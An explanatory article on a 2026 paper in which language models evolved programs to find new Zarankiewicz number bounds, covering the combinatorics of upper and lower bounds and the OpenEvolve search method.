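# New Zarankiewicz numbers found by language models for under $30 a case

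## What was reported and the problem it concerns

A Zarankiewicz number is the largest number of ones that a table of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden block of ones. The block's rows and columns need not be next to each other in the table. The numbers are named after the Polish mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz, who posed the problem in 1951. They belong to extremal combinatorics, which studies how dense a structure can become before some pattern has to appear in it. Nobody has a general formula for the numbers, so mathematicians work out individual values and collect them in tables.

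In May 2026, the working paper *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) added entries to one of these tables. The researchers had large language models (LLMs) write and rewrite short programs that each output a grid of zeros and ones, and kept the programs whose grids held the most ones. The current version of the paper has four authors: Jay Bhan and Srinivasan Raghuraman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Nicole Nobili of ETH Zürich, and Patrick Langer of ETH Zürich and Stanford. Bhan and Nobili are joint first authors. Saurabh (2026), in *Five improved lower bounds for Zarankiewicz numbers z(m,n;3,3)*, cites the second version under three names, without Raghuraman.

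The team tried 51 table sizes, each of which counts here as one case. The forbidden block was always 3 by 3. For 44 of the cases nobody had established the exact value, and the team closed three of them:

- Z(11,21,3,3) = 116
- Z(11,22,3,3) = 121
- Z(12,22,3,3) = 132

The first two numbers in each bracket give the size of the table, and the last two give the size of the forbidden block. For the other 41 open cases, the team reported a number of ones that can be reached but did not show that it is the maximum. The remaining seven cases had known maxima. The search reached four of these and fell short of three, so the 41 new figures may not all be maxima. The team put the cost at $15 to $30 for an attempt at one table size, whether or not the attempt settles the value.

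### From graphs to tables

Most of the literature states the problem in terms of graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. In a bipartite graph, the vertices fall into two groups and every edge joins a vertex in one group to a vertex in the other. For example, people and the clubs they belong to form a bipartite graph, with an edge for each membership. If s people belong to the same t clubs, the graph contains a complete bipartite graph K_{s,t}, in which each of s vertices in one group has an edge to each of t vertices in the other. The Zarankiewicz number Z(m,n,s,t) is the largest number of edges in a bipartite graph with m vertices in the first group and n in the second that contains no K_{s,t}.

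The same graph can be written as a matrix, a table with one row for each person and one column for each club. An entry is one if the person belongs to the club and zero if not. The number of edges is then the number of ones, and a K_{s,t} is an s-by-t submatrix of all ones, meaning s rows and t columns with a one everywhere they cross. Bhan and colleagues use the matrix form partly because benchmarks show that language models still have trouble reasoning about graphs directly.

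For s = t = 3, a matrix is valid if it has no all-ones 3-by-3 submatrix. This means that no three rows share ones in more than two columns. Davies, Gill and Horsley (2024), in *Improved upper bounds on Zarankiewicz numbers*, express the same condition by treating each column as the set of rows where it has a one. A matrix is then valid if no three rows appear together in more than two of these sets.

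Notation varies between authors, and a difference in definition can mislead readers. Zarankiewicz asked for the smallest number of points in a square grid that forces the forbidden pattern to appear. Most recent authors instead use the largest number that can avoid the pattern, which is one less. *An attack on Zarankiewicz's problem through SAT solving* (Tan, 2022) translates Zarankiewicz's original French and then adopts the newer definition.

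### A small case worked in full

The idea is easiest to see in a 3-by-3 matrix with a forbidden block of 2 by 2. Six ones fit:

```
1 1 0
1 0 1
0 1 1
```

Any two of these rows share a one in only one column, and an all-ones 2-by-2 submatrix needs two such columns. So Z(3,3,2,2) is at least 6.

A 3-by-3 matrix with seven ones must contain a 2-by-2 submatrix of all ones. There are nine 2-by-2 submatrices, because there are three ways to choose two rows and three ways to choose two columns. Each cell lies in four of them, because there are two choices for the other row and two for the other column. The matrix's two zeros therefore lie in at most eight of the nine submatrices, which leaves at least one with only ones. So Z(3,3,2,2) is exactly 6.

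The best matrix has three zeros, no two of them in the same row or column. The same arrangement works for slightly larger matrices. Deleting a row and a column from a 4-by-4 matrix leaves a 3-by-3 submatrix and removes at most two of three zeros placed this way, so a 4-by-4 matrix with 13 ones can avoid an all-ones 3-by-3 submatrix. By the same reasoning, so can a 5-by-5 matrix with five zeros and 20 ones. Both numbers of ones are the maximum possible. Tan cites a proof that such patterns are the only best ones, up to reordering, for square matrices with sides less than twice that of the forbidden block, and adds that the problem becomes very complicated soon after. At the sizes in the May paper, half the cells have to be zeros. The best 11-by-22 matrix, for example, has 121 ones in 242 cells.

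### Lower bounds, upper bounds and open cases

The two halves of the small example are different kinds of proof. The first half is a single matrix that anyone can check, and it establishes a lower bound, a number of ones that can be reached. The second half covers every matrix with seven ones and establishes an upper bound, a number of ones that no valid matrix can exceed. When the two bounds are equal, the exact value is known.

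A construction proves only a lower bound. A valid 11-by-21 matrix with 116 ones proves that Z(11,21,3,3) is at least 116, but another valid matrix might have 117. There are 2^231 ways to fill a matrix of that size with zeros and ones, a 70-digit number, so nobody can check them all. A long search that fails to find a valid matrix with 117 ones doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have missed it.

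Earlier work had already proved the upper bounds in the three closed cases. Tan's table gives upper bounds of 121 for 11 by 22 and 132 for 12 by 22, from a general formula that Steven Roman proved in 1975. For 11 by 21 the formula gives 117, which Davies and colleagues lowered to 116 by adding constraints to the linear program behind it. Without their improvement, the matrix with 116 ones that the language models' program produced would have been one short of the upper bound, and the case would have stayed open. The models contributed only matrices that reach these published bounds, and the 12-by-22 matrix has an older source. *Exact Zarankiewicz Values On Two Finite Frontier Slices* (Afrasyab, 2026) treats that value as prior material and takes its matrix from a classical design.

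A lower bound can also be optimal before anyone has proved it. Bhan and colleagues found a 13 by 22 matrix with 137 ones when the best upper bound was 140. In August 2026 Afrasyab proved, by a separate and much longer argument, that 138 ones are impossible, so 137 is the maximum.

Tan's table for s = t = 3 covers matrices of up to 16 rows and 23 columns. The entries in bold are exact values. The rest are only upper bounds, and each of these is an open case. An open case is not a famous conjecture, and closing one settles no general statement, because the exact values follow no pattern that Tan could discern beyond growing with the size of the table.

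The well-known open questions concern how the numbers grow as the tables become very large. In 1954 Tamás Kővári, Vera Sós and Pál Turán proved that, for an n-by-n table and fixed s = t, the maximum grows no faster than n^(2 − 1/s). Nobody knows whether the maximum grows at this rate for every s. It does for s = 3, because a construction from the 1960s, using points and spheres in a finite geometry, reaches n^(5/3). The May paper concerns the exact maximum in tables small enough to print on a page, not its growth rate.

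Few people had worked on lower bounds for these entries. Bhan and colleagues believe that theirs are the first explicit ones for the sizes they considered. Some of the gaps were filled soon after others began working on them. *Seven Exact Finite Zarankiewicz Numbers from a Single 13 x 18 Core* (2026), by S. Hou, found the exact values for seven more sizes in August. The known bounds are also scattered over several papers, so a compilation can miss some. For 16 by 18, the May paper lists an upper bound of 146, but Saurabh points out that a bound of 140 had been in print since 2016.

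### What the numbers are good for

One use of Zarankiewicz numbers is in Ramsey theory, the study of how large a structure must be before every way of colouring it contains a one-coloured pattern. *Zarankiewicz Numbers and Bipartite Ramsey Numbers* (Collins, Riasanovsky, Wallace and Radziszowski, 2016) connects the two subjects. The graph K_{b,b} has b vertices on each side, with every vertex on the left joined to every vertex on the right. The bipartite Ramsey number b(s,t) is the smallest b for which every colouring of the edges of K_{b,b} with two colours contains a K_{s,s} in the first colour or a K_{t,t} in the second.

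Upper bounds on Zarankiewicz numbers give upper bounds on these Ramsey numbers by counting edges. A complete bipartite graph with five vertices on each side has 25 edges. A 5-by-5 matrix without an all-ones 2-by-2 submatrix has at most 12 ones, so two colours that both avoid K_{2,2} can cover at most 24 edges. Every two-colouring therefore contains a one-coloured K_{2,2}, and b(2,2) is at most 5.

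Communication complexity uses the matrix form to study how many bits two parties must exchange to compute a function when each holds only part of the input. One party's possible inputs label the rows, the other's label the columns, and the cells hold the answers. A short exchange is possible only if a few rectangles can cover the matrix, where a rectangle is a choice of rows and columns whose shared cells all hold the same answer. If a matrix has many ones but no large all-ones rectangle, covering the ones takes many rectangles and the parties need many bits. In the 3-by-3 example above, an all-ones rectangle can cover at most two of the six ones, so covering them takes at least three rectangles.

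Bhan and colleagues also mention circuit complexity, property testing and cryptography. All of these uses are for Zarankiewicz bounds in general, and the team names no application for the values at 11 by 21 or the other two sizes.

### Why 3-by-3 blocks, and why these sizes

The team wanted a square forbidden block because an m-by-n matrix then has the same maximum as an n-by-m one. The 2-by-2 block is the first interesting choice, and others have studied it extensively. Finite projective planes provide optimal matrices for this block. A finite projective plane is a system of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line. Making a row for each point and a column for each line gives a matrix in which no two rows share ones in more than one column. The smallest plane has seven points and seven lines, and gives a 7-by-7 matrix with 21 ones. According to Tan, this link to geometry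 does not carry over to larger blocks, and Roman's formula also appears to be less sharp for them, especially when the matrix has similar numbers of rows and columns. The 3-by-3 block was the natural next target.

The sizes range from 9 to 16 rows and 17 to 23 columns. They border the region of known values, which ends roughly where the computation became too demanding. Tan used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, on a single laptop and reached a practical limit at around 100 ones. Most of the open entries are above that limit, with upper bounds as high as 175 for 16 by 23.

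Very wide tables are also easy. A table with 11 rows has 165 different triples of rows, and each triple may have ones together in at most two columns. If there are at least 330 columns, each triple can have two columns of its own, with ones in just those three rows, and every remaining column can have two ones. Karel Čulík proved in 1956 that no arrangement has more ones. The hard sizes lie in between, too large for Tan's exhaustive methods and far too narrow for Čulík's theorem.

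The range contains 56 sizes, 44 of which had no established value. At least three of the seven known cases (8 by 23, 15 by 16 and 16 by 16) lie just outside this range, although Bhan and colleagues write that all seven come from it. The search reached the known maximum in four cases, these three and 9 by 22.

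## How upper bounds on Zarankiewicz numbers are proved

The three exact values in the May paper depend on upper bounds from earlier work. The proofs of these bounds all start from the same count, and most later work tries to show that some matrices allowed by the count cannot exist.

### Counting triples of rows

Suppose a valid matrix has m rows and n columns, with c_1 ones in the first column, c_2 in the second and so on. Write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Column j then has ones in C(c_j,3) different triples of rows. The matrix has C(m,3) triples of rows in all, and each of them can have ones together in at most two columns. Therefore

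C(c_1,3) + C(c_2,3) + … + C(c_n,3) ≤ 2·C(m,3).

The right-hand side is a capacity, and each column uses part of it. For a general s-by-t block, sets of s rows replace the triples and t − 1 replaces the 2.

With 12 rows there are 220 triples, so the capacity is 440. A column with six ones uses C(6,3) = 20 of that capacity, so 22 such columns use all of it. They hold 132 ones.

To rule out 133 ones, we find the arrangement that uses the least capacity. Moving a one from a column with a ones to a column with b ones removes C(a−1,2) triples and adds C(b,2). If a is at least b + 2, the move never increases the total, so spreading the ones as evenly as possible minimizes it. With 133 ones in 22 columns, 21 columns have six ones and one has seven, which uses 420 + 35 = 455 triples. This exceeds the capacity of 440, so no valid 12-by-22 matrix has 133 ones.

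The same arithmetic covers the other two sizes:

| Size | Capacity | Most ones the count allows | Cheapest columns | Capacity used | Needed for one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 by 22 | 440 | 132 | 22 sixes | 440 | 455 |
| 11 by 22 | 330 | 121 | 11 sixes, 11 fives | 330 | 340 |
| 11 by 21 | 330 | 117 | 12 sixes, 9 fives | 330 | 340 |

Counting triples of columns instead of rows also gives an upper bound, but a weaker one for wide tables. For a 12 by 22 table, this bound is 150 ones.

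A matrix may not exist even if its number of ones stays within the capacity. At 11 by 21 the count allows 117 ones, but the true maximum is 116. At 12 by 22 the count's limit of 132 is reached. This requires every triple of rows to appear in exactly two columns, which a classical 12-point design achieves.

### Roman's bound

Roman's 1975 bound turns the count into a formula by replacing a curve with a straight line. Choose a whole number k, and consider C(v,s) as v, the number of ones in a column, varies. The line through the values at v = k and v = k + 1 has slope C(k,s−1), because C(k+1,s) − C(k,s) = C(k,s−1). The values of C(v,s) curve upwards, so none of them lies below this line:

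C(v,s) ≥ C(k,s) + C(k,s−1)·(v − k).

Now add this up over all n columns. If the matrix has E ones in total, the capacity inequality gives

n·C(k,s) + C(k,s−1)·(E − kn) ≤ (t−1)·C(m,s).

Since C(k,s)/C(k,s−1) = (k−s+1)/s, solving for E gives Roman's bound:

E ≤ (t−1)·C(m,s)/C(k,s−1) + (k+1)(s−1)n/s.

The inequality holds for every k from s − 1 upwards, so one can use whichever k gives the smallest result. For a 3-by-3 block and k = 5, it becomes

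E ≤ C(m,3)/5 + 4n.

At 12 by 22 this is 44 + 88 = 132. At 11 by 22 it is 33 + 88 = 121, and at 11 by 21 it is 33 + 84 = 117. These match the table because the line for k = 5 is exact for columns with five or six ones, and the arrangements that use the least capacity contain only such columns. Any other column uses more capacity than the line gives. A column with four ones uses four units more, and a column with seven uses five more.

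In *A congruence obstruction to Roman's bound for Zarankiewicz numbers*, Sadhu (2026) describes Roman's inequality as still the best general upper bound when s is at least 3. Better bounds exist for particular sizes, such as 11 by 21.

### Why 11 by 21 stops at 116

The published bound of 116 comes from a paper by Davies and colleagues, posted in 2024 and published in *Discrete Mathematics* in 2026. For this size, the idea behind their method reduces to a short argument about pairs of rows.

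A matrix with 117 ones would use the whole capacity of 330. It would have twelve columns with six ones and nine with five, and every triple of rows would appear in exactly two columns. Any two rows form a triple with each of the other nine rows, and these nine triples must appear 18 times in total. A column of six that contains the pair accounts for four appearances, and a column of five accounts for three. The only ways to reach 18 are three columns of six and two of five, or six columns of five. Every pair therefore lies in at least two columns of five.

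There are 55 pairs of rows, so the columns with five ones must contain pairs at least 110 times. Each such column contains ten pairs, so nine of them contain only 90, and 117 ones are impossible. At 11 by 22, a matrix with 121 ones has eleven columns with five ones, which contain exactly the required 110 pairs, so the argument doesn't lower that bound.

Davies and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are n_2, n_3 and so on, where n_i is the number of columns with i ones. The program maximises the total number of ones, given the number of columns and the capacity for triples. The n_i can be fractional, and the maximum is Roman's bound.

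The added constraints concern smaller sets of rows. With 11 rows, a pair can lie in at most four columns of six or more ones, because four such columns use at least 16 of its 18 available appearances and a fifth would need four more. The pair can lie in a fifth column only if some of its columns are shorter. Adding this up over all pairs gives a limit on the whole matrix. If every column has at least four ones, the limit is

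5n_5 + 15n_6 + 21n_7 + 28n_8 + … ≤ 220.

Nine fives and twelve sixes give 45 + 180 = 225, which violates the constraint. The team also derived a closed formula from constraints of this type. At 11 by 21, it gives about 116.7, which rounds down to 116.

For 3-by-3 blocks, the stronger program improved Roman's bound in 29 of the 44 cases that were open when Bhan and colleagues began. In 25 of these cases the bound fell by one, and in the other four it fell by two. In a test over several block sizes and tables with up to 60 rows and columns, constraints on sets of s − 1 rows, such as the pairs above, gave the same result on their own as the full set of constraints about 97.5% of the time.

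Remainders can also rule out matrices when applied to single rows. Sadhu used this in August 2026 to show that Roman's bound is too high for many sizes, including 9 by 23, one of the May paper's open cases. Roman's bound there is 104. Apart from two exceptional patterns that fail for similar reasons, a matrix with 104 ones would need eleven columns with four ones and twelve with five. These columns use 164 of the 168 allowed appearances of triples, leaving four unused.

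Each row belongs to 28 triples, which can appear 56 times in total. A column with four ones uses three of these appearances if it contains the row, and a column with five ones uses six. Both are multiples of three and 56 is two more than a multiple of three, so every row has at least two unused appearances. The total over the nine rows is at least 18, which counts each unused appearance three times, once for each row in the triple. There must therefore be at least six unused appearances, but only four are available, so the upper bound at 9 by 23 falls to 103. Sadhu's theorem does not cover any of the other open cases in the May paper.

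### Deleting a row or a column

Bounds for small tables also limit larger ones. Suppose a valid m-by-n matrix has E ones. Its columns have E/n ones on average, so at least one column has no more than that. Deleting this column cannot create an all-ones block, and it leaves a valid matrix with n − 1 columns and at least E − E/n ones. That number cannot exceed the maximum for the smaller table. Rearranging gives the deletion lemma, in the form that Afrasyab uses:

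Z(m,n,s,t) ≤ n/(n−1) · Z(m,n−1,s,t), rounded down.

The same proof works for rows. By the lemma, the upper bound for 11 by 21 implies the upper bounds for the other two closed cases. The bound for 11 by 21 is 116, so adding a column gives 22/21 × 116, which rounds down to 121 for 11 by 22. Adding a row then gives 12/11 × 121 = 132 for 12 by 22.

The lemma also gives a second proof of the upper bound of 116 for 11 by 21. Tan's table gives an exact value of 101 for 11 by 18. If an 11-by-21 matrix had 117 ones, some column would have at most five, and deleting it would leave at least 112 ones in 20 columns. Repeating the step would leave at least 107 in 19 columns and then 102 in 18, one more than the maximum.

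Tan's 2022 table thus already implied the bound of 116, although it lists Roman's 117 there. Bhan and colleagues took their upper bounds from Tan and from Davies and colleagues, but settling this case did not require the stronger linear program. The same deletions give upper bounds of 106 at 11 by 19 and 111 at 11 by 20, where Davies and colleagues list 108 and 112.

### Building every candidate

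In a 2016 paper connecting these numbers to Ramsey theory, Collins and colleagues combined the triple count with the deletion lemma. Their algorithm worked through a table from small sizes to large ones, lowering each bound where either argument allowed it. Where these arguments weren't enough, they used exhaustive search, and any improvement then carried over to larger sizes.

The exhaustive search reverses deletion by building large matrices from small ones. If a large matrix with many ones exists, deleting rows and columns one at a time must leave a small matrix that is also dense. The team generated every small matrix of that kind, counting matrices that differ only in the order of their rows or columns as the same. They then added rows and columns back in every allowed way. If this produces no full-size matrix with enough ones, no such matrix exists.

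The order of the deletions matters because the number of ones is rounded at each step. In one Ramsey calculation, the team was looking for 16-by-16 matrices with at least 189 ones, no 5-by-5 block of ones and no 2-by-2 block of zeros. Deleting a row and a column alternately guaranteed a 7-by-7 matrix with at least 39 ones, and 1,619 such matrices meet the conditions. A better order guaranteed at least 42 ones, which left 33 starting matrices. The final computation took less than half an hour on a laptop and found a single 16-by-16 matrix, with 192 ones.

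For 3-by-3 blocks, the results can be much stronger than those from linear programming. At 15 by 17, Roman's bound is 134 and Davies and colleagues lowered it to 132, but the 2016 table already had 126. Deletion explains most of the difference. The table's bound of 110 at 13 by 17 implies 118 at 14 by 17, which implies 126 at 15 by 17. Two August 2026 papers gave matrices that reach 126. The 2016 table ends at 18 by 18, so it doesn't include the three closed cases. According to *Seven Exact Finite Zarankiewicz Numbers from a Single 13 x 18 Core*, the May paper did not use the table's tighter entries for comparison.

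Exhaustive search requires much more computation as tables grow. Collins and colleagues wanted to reduce their upper bound for 17 by 17 tables from 141 to 140, which would have settled a three-colour Ramsey number, but the computation took too long.

Tan's method uses a SAT solver instead. Each cell becomes a variable that is true for a one and false for a zero. For each choice of three rows and three columns, a condition requires at least one of the nine cells to be zero. An 11-by-18 matrix has 134,640 of these conditions. Further conditions fix the total number of ones at a guess, w. Any solution the solver finds is a valid matrix with w ones. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the maximum is below w, because removing ones from a valid matrix with more than w ones would give a valid matrix with exactly w. Most SAT solvers can also write out a proof of impossibility for another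 program to check.

The main difficulty is symmetry. Reordering the rows and columns of an 11-by-18 matrix can produce more than 10^23 versions of it, and a solver could end up rejecting each one separately. Tan therefore split the problem by the number of ones in each row and column, and used the triple count to discard impossible combinations before running the solver. Tan also required rows or columns with equal numbers of ones to follow a fixed sorted order. This removes most but not all of the duplicates.

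### How the maximum grows

For large tables, a cruder version of the same count gives the Kővári–Sós–Turán theorem. Let c = E/n be the average number of ones in a column. Replacing C(c,s) with the smaller quantity (c − s + 1)^s/s!, and C(m,s) with the larger quantity m^s/s!, turns the capacity inequality into

n·(c − s + 1)^s ≤ (t−1)·m^s.

Solving for E = cn gives, up to the strictness of the inequality, the bound that Davies and colleagues quote:

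Z(m,n,s,t) < (t−1)^(1/s)·m·n^(1−1/s) + (s−1)n.

For an n-by-n table with s and t fixed, the first term grows like n^(2−1/s). The formula is of little use for small tables. For a 12-by-22 table with no 3-by-3 block of ones, it gives an upper bound of 162 ones, 30 more than Roman's bound.

Constructions reach the rate n^(2−1/s) for s = 2 when t ≥ 2, and for s = 3 when t ≥ 3. More generally, according to *Explicit thresholds in a generalized Turán problem for K_{3,t}-free graphs* (2026), Noga Alon, Lajos Rónyai and Tibor Szabó gave constructions for every t ≥ (s−1)! + 1. For s = 4, this means t ≥ 7.

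The 3-by-3 case is known more precisely. The theorem above gives a leading term of 2^(1/3)·n^(5/3), where the coefficient is about 1.26. Zoltán Füredi lowered the coefficient to 1 in 1996, a result Collins and colleagues cite. Brown's theorem, as *The strong (non-induced) Turán numbers* (2026) states it, gives graphs on n vertices with about n^(5/3)/2 edges and no K_{3,3}. If the vertices label both the rows and the columns of a matrix, each edge produces two ones, so the matrix has about n^(5/3) ones, which matches Füredi's coefficient.

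OpenAI disproved a broader conjecture about such growth rates in 2026. Paul Erdős had conjectured that the exponent is at most 2 − 1/r for every bipartite graph of degeneracy at most r, meaning every subgraph has a vertex with at most r edges. MathWorld's *Erdős Degeneracy Conjecture* describes an AI-generated counterexample for r = 2. The counterexample does not affect the Kővári–Sós–Turán theorem, which is proved and concerns complete bipartite graphs.

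The smallest square block that the known constructions do not cover is 4 by 4. In September 2026, *The strong (non-induced) Turán numbers* described the growth rate for general square blocks as known only in some cases. In October 2026, *Spectral Turán problems for complete bipartite expansions in linear hypergraphs* still required t > (s−1)! for its constructions.

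## How the language models search for programs

Bhan and colleagues searched for matrices that come close to the published upper bounds by repeatedly giving their more successful programs back to the language models to improve.

### Why the models write programs

A program can check its own matrix and try again thousands of times without another call to the model. If the model instead wrote out all 242 zeros and ones of an 11-by-22 matrix itself, every new attempt would need another call. A single misplaced 1 can make the matrix invalid, because each cell belongs to 9,450 different 3-by-3 submatrices.

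A program can also describe a regular matrix briefly. The program that found an 11-by-22 matrix with 121 ones splits the matrix into two 11-by-11 blocks. Within a block, each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. The top rows of the two blocks determine the rest of the matrix. There are 2^22 ways to fill these two rows, about four million, compared with 2^242 ways to fill the whole matrix.

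The idea comes from FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, argue that most problems people care about have structured solutions, which a program describes more concisely than a list does. For example, a few lines of their code generate a set of 237,984 vectors. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, add that many different programs can produce the same best object. Cell-by-cell improvement can get stuck on irregular objects, but these may have no simple program, so a search over programs is less likely to end at one. This advantage depends on the problem, since the best matrix for a given size may be irregular.

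The main drawback is speed. Calling a language model takes vastly longer than changing one cell, so if each program builds only one matrix, the method tests far fewer matrices than an ordinary search. Georgiev and colleagues deal with this by having the models write programs that do the searching. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single call to the model can then lead to millions of tests. The program that found an 11 by 21 matrix with 116 ones works this way. It starts from a matrix with 111 ones and tries up to 300 times to improve it by removing a few ones at random and refilling the gaps.

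Writing a program can include writing a matrix. Of the seven programs that Bhan and colleagues print, the ones for 8 by 23 and 15 by 16 do little more than output a finished matrix written into the code. They do not explain how these matrices got there. A comment in the program for 16 by 16 describes its starting matrix as the best from a previous run, which suggests that the models saw earlier matrices as well as earlier programs.

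### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve

To use FunSearch, a researcher supplies an evaluator and a program with one function to fill in. The evaluator is fixed code that runs each candidate program and scores its output. In one problem, the fixed part of the program added vectors to a set one at a time, and the model wrote only the function that decided their order. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of this function, sorted by score, and the model wrote the next version.

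Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one and collected about a million samples from it. They describe the model as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas, and believe it makes little use of the problem's context. Luck also mattered, since only four of 140 runs found the best set in one difficult case.

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of samples are enough and that stronger models give better results, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. The prompts also include more information, such as written instructions, relevant papers and the results of earlier programs.

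For many mathematical problems, the team evolved search programs and gave each new program the best object found so far. Often, several programs run in sequence produced the final object. Early programs made large gains from simple or random starting points, and later ones refined objects that were already good.

OpenEvolve, Asankhaya Sharma's open-source implementation of the same method, appeared in May 2025, four days after the date on the AlphaEvolve paper. It accepts models from different companies, so Bhan and colleagues could combine Google's Gemini with Anthropic's Claude.

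The launch post, *OpenEvolve* (2025), describes a test in which the programs had to pack 26 circles into a unit square and maximise the sum of their radii. The first program arranged the circles in rings and reached about 1.87. By generation 100, the programs were using a grid, which gave about 2.32. The final program used a standard numerical optimiser and reached 2.634, close to AlphaEvolve's 2.635. Here too, the search moved from programs that build an object directly to programs that look for one.

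| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | Bhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code the models change | One function, up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines | A marked section of a Python file |
| Samples | About a million | Thousands | At least 300 for each table size |
| Models | Codey | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 |

### One iteration

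OpenEvolve starts each iteration by choosing a parent, the program that the model will change. Always choosing the highest-scoring program would soon fill the population with near copies of it. OpenEvolve's documentation describes two ways to keep the population varied.

One method, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features such as the length of the code and how much it differs from other programs. Each cell of the grid keeps only its best program. A short program that scores 108 can therefore stay in the grid even if a long one scores 110, but another program in the same cell that scores 109 would replace it. According to *GAE* (2026), a new program replaces the one in its cell only if it scores strictly higher.

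The other is to divide the population into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange some of their best programs. This keeps one poor idea from taking over the whole search. The sample settings in the documentation have 500 programs on five islands, with an exchange every 20 generations. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) adds that OpenEvolve also keeps a separate record of the best program, so that program survives whatever happens to the islands.

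Most parents are high-scoring programs, but some come from parts of the population that the search has used less. In the circle-packing test, the setting that favours high scorers started at 0.7. According to the *OpenEvolve* post, a second stage lowered it to 0.6 and used more islands to get past a plateau. Bhan and colleagues say only that they choose parents based on score. They don't report their population size, number of islands or balance between high scorers and other programs, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess these settings.

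OpenEvolve then builds a prompt from the parent's code and some other programs. With the sample settings, the prompt includes three of the best programs, two chosen for variety, and any error messages from earlier runs. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) treats the choice of these extra programs as a separate component because they change the prompt but not which program the model edits. The model replies with either replacements for passages in the parent or a complete new program.

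In the printed Zarankiewicz programs, the code that builds the matrices is inside the section marked for editing, and the table size is outside it. The evaluator runs the new program, which returns two matrices. It checks the first matrix for all-ones 3-by-3 submatrices and scores the program mainly on how many ones that matrix has. OpenEvolve stores the program with its score, and the next iteration begins.

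Most iterations contribute nothing to the final program. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using OpenEvolve and three other frameworks. On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run was typically only six changes away from the starting program. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. None of the 16 tasks was a Zarankiewicz problem, but each phase of the May search was also 100 iterations long.

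### No training of the models

A program's score affects only whether the search keeps the program and shows it to the models later. Bhan and colleagues did not train the models' weights, the internal numbers that determine their output, so any improvement in what Claude Opus 4.6 writes during the search comes from the programs in its prompt. The word "reinforced" in the title of the May paper may suggest reinforcement learning, but that method uses rewards to change a model's weights.

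The search also restarts for each table size from a program whose matrices contain few ones, so a good idea found at 11 by 21 does not automatically carry over to 11 by 22.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025) builds on OpenEvolve but also updates the model's weights during the search, using reinforcement learning. It used small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion weights, on a machine with eight graphics processors. The May team left the weights unchanged, so it could use large commercial models that it could not have trained.

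### The schedule

The search at each of the 51 table sizes had at least three phases of 100 iterations. In each iteration, the system chose a model at random with fixed probabilities. In phase one, these were 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Phase two replaced Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, and phase three raised the share of Opus to 60%. If each iteration makes one call, the expected numbers are:

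| Phase | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Two | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Three | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 100 |

The actual numbers vary because the choice is random. The standard deviation for Flash is about 8.5 calls, so most searches would make between 143 and 177 Flash calls in the three phases. The three phases total 15,300 iterations over all 51 sizes.

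Bhan and colleagues chose this schedule after some experiments, which they do not describe. Phase one uses the same pair of models that, according to the *OpenEvolve* post, worked best for circle packing.

The paper is not entirely clear about whether each phase builds on the one before. Its pseudocode for a phase begins with the simple starting program and a best count of zero, so every phase would start over. But the team saved its best program every ten iterations and compared the best count from one phase to the next, so later phases probably continued from earlier results.

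After phase three, the team compared the best number of ones with the best at the end of phase two. If the number had risen but was still below the published upper bound, they ran another 100 iterations with the same mix of models as in phase three. They repeated this until the search reached the upper bound or went a whole phase without improvement.

Suppose a search reaches 108 ones after phase two and 110 after phase three, and the upper bound is 112. It then runs a fourth phase. If that phase also ends at 110, the search stops after 400 iterations, with an expected 200 calls to Flash, 40 to Sonnet and 160 to Opus.

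This rule gives a search more time after phase three only if it made progress in that phase, regardless of how far it is from the upper bound. When the published upper bound is too high, as at 13 by 22, the search can stop only after a phase without progress.

A phase without progress is weak evidence that a matrix is the best possible, because the three searches that fell short of known maxima also stopped under this rule.

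### Cheap and expensive models

Bhan and colleagues found that cheaper models, Flash and Sonnet, could design a basic program, but that improving it enough to bring the number of ones close to the upper bound required stronger models. The team also noticed that some programs relied too heavily on random search, and discouraged changes that reduced a program to random search alone. Three of the seven printed programs still remove ones at random from a good matrix and then refill it.

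The team reports no ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to measure its effect. The schedule makes it hard to judge the models from the main results. Opus joined only after 100 iterations, when the search had already produced better programs, and Sonnet was never used to improve those later programs. Flash still made about 40% of the calls in phase three, and the paper does not identify which model wrote the decisive changes. A fair test would run the same table sizes several times with Flash alone and compare the results with the mixed schedule's. The instruction against random search would need a similar test, with some runs leaving it out.

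Georgiev and colleagues compared models using AlphaEvolve on other problems. On a problem about an inequality for functions, they ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with a more expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its output cost about 30 times less, so running it many times was the most economical way to beat the published bound. On a harder problem in finite geometry, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions, which fits what the May team observed. Georgiev and colleagues also found that expensive models alone sometimes did worse than a mixture, possibly because weaker models add variety.

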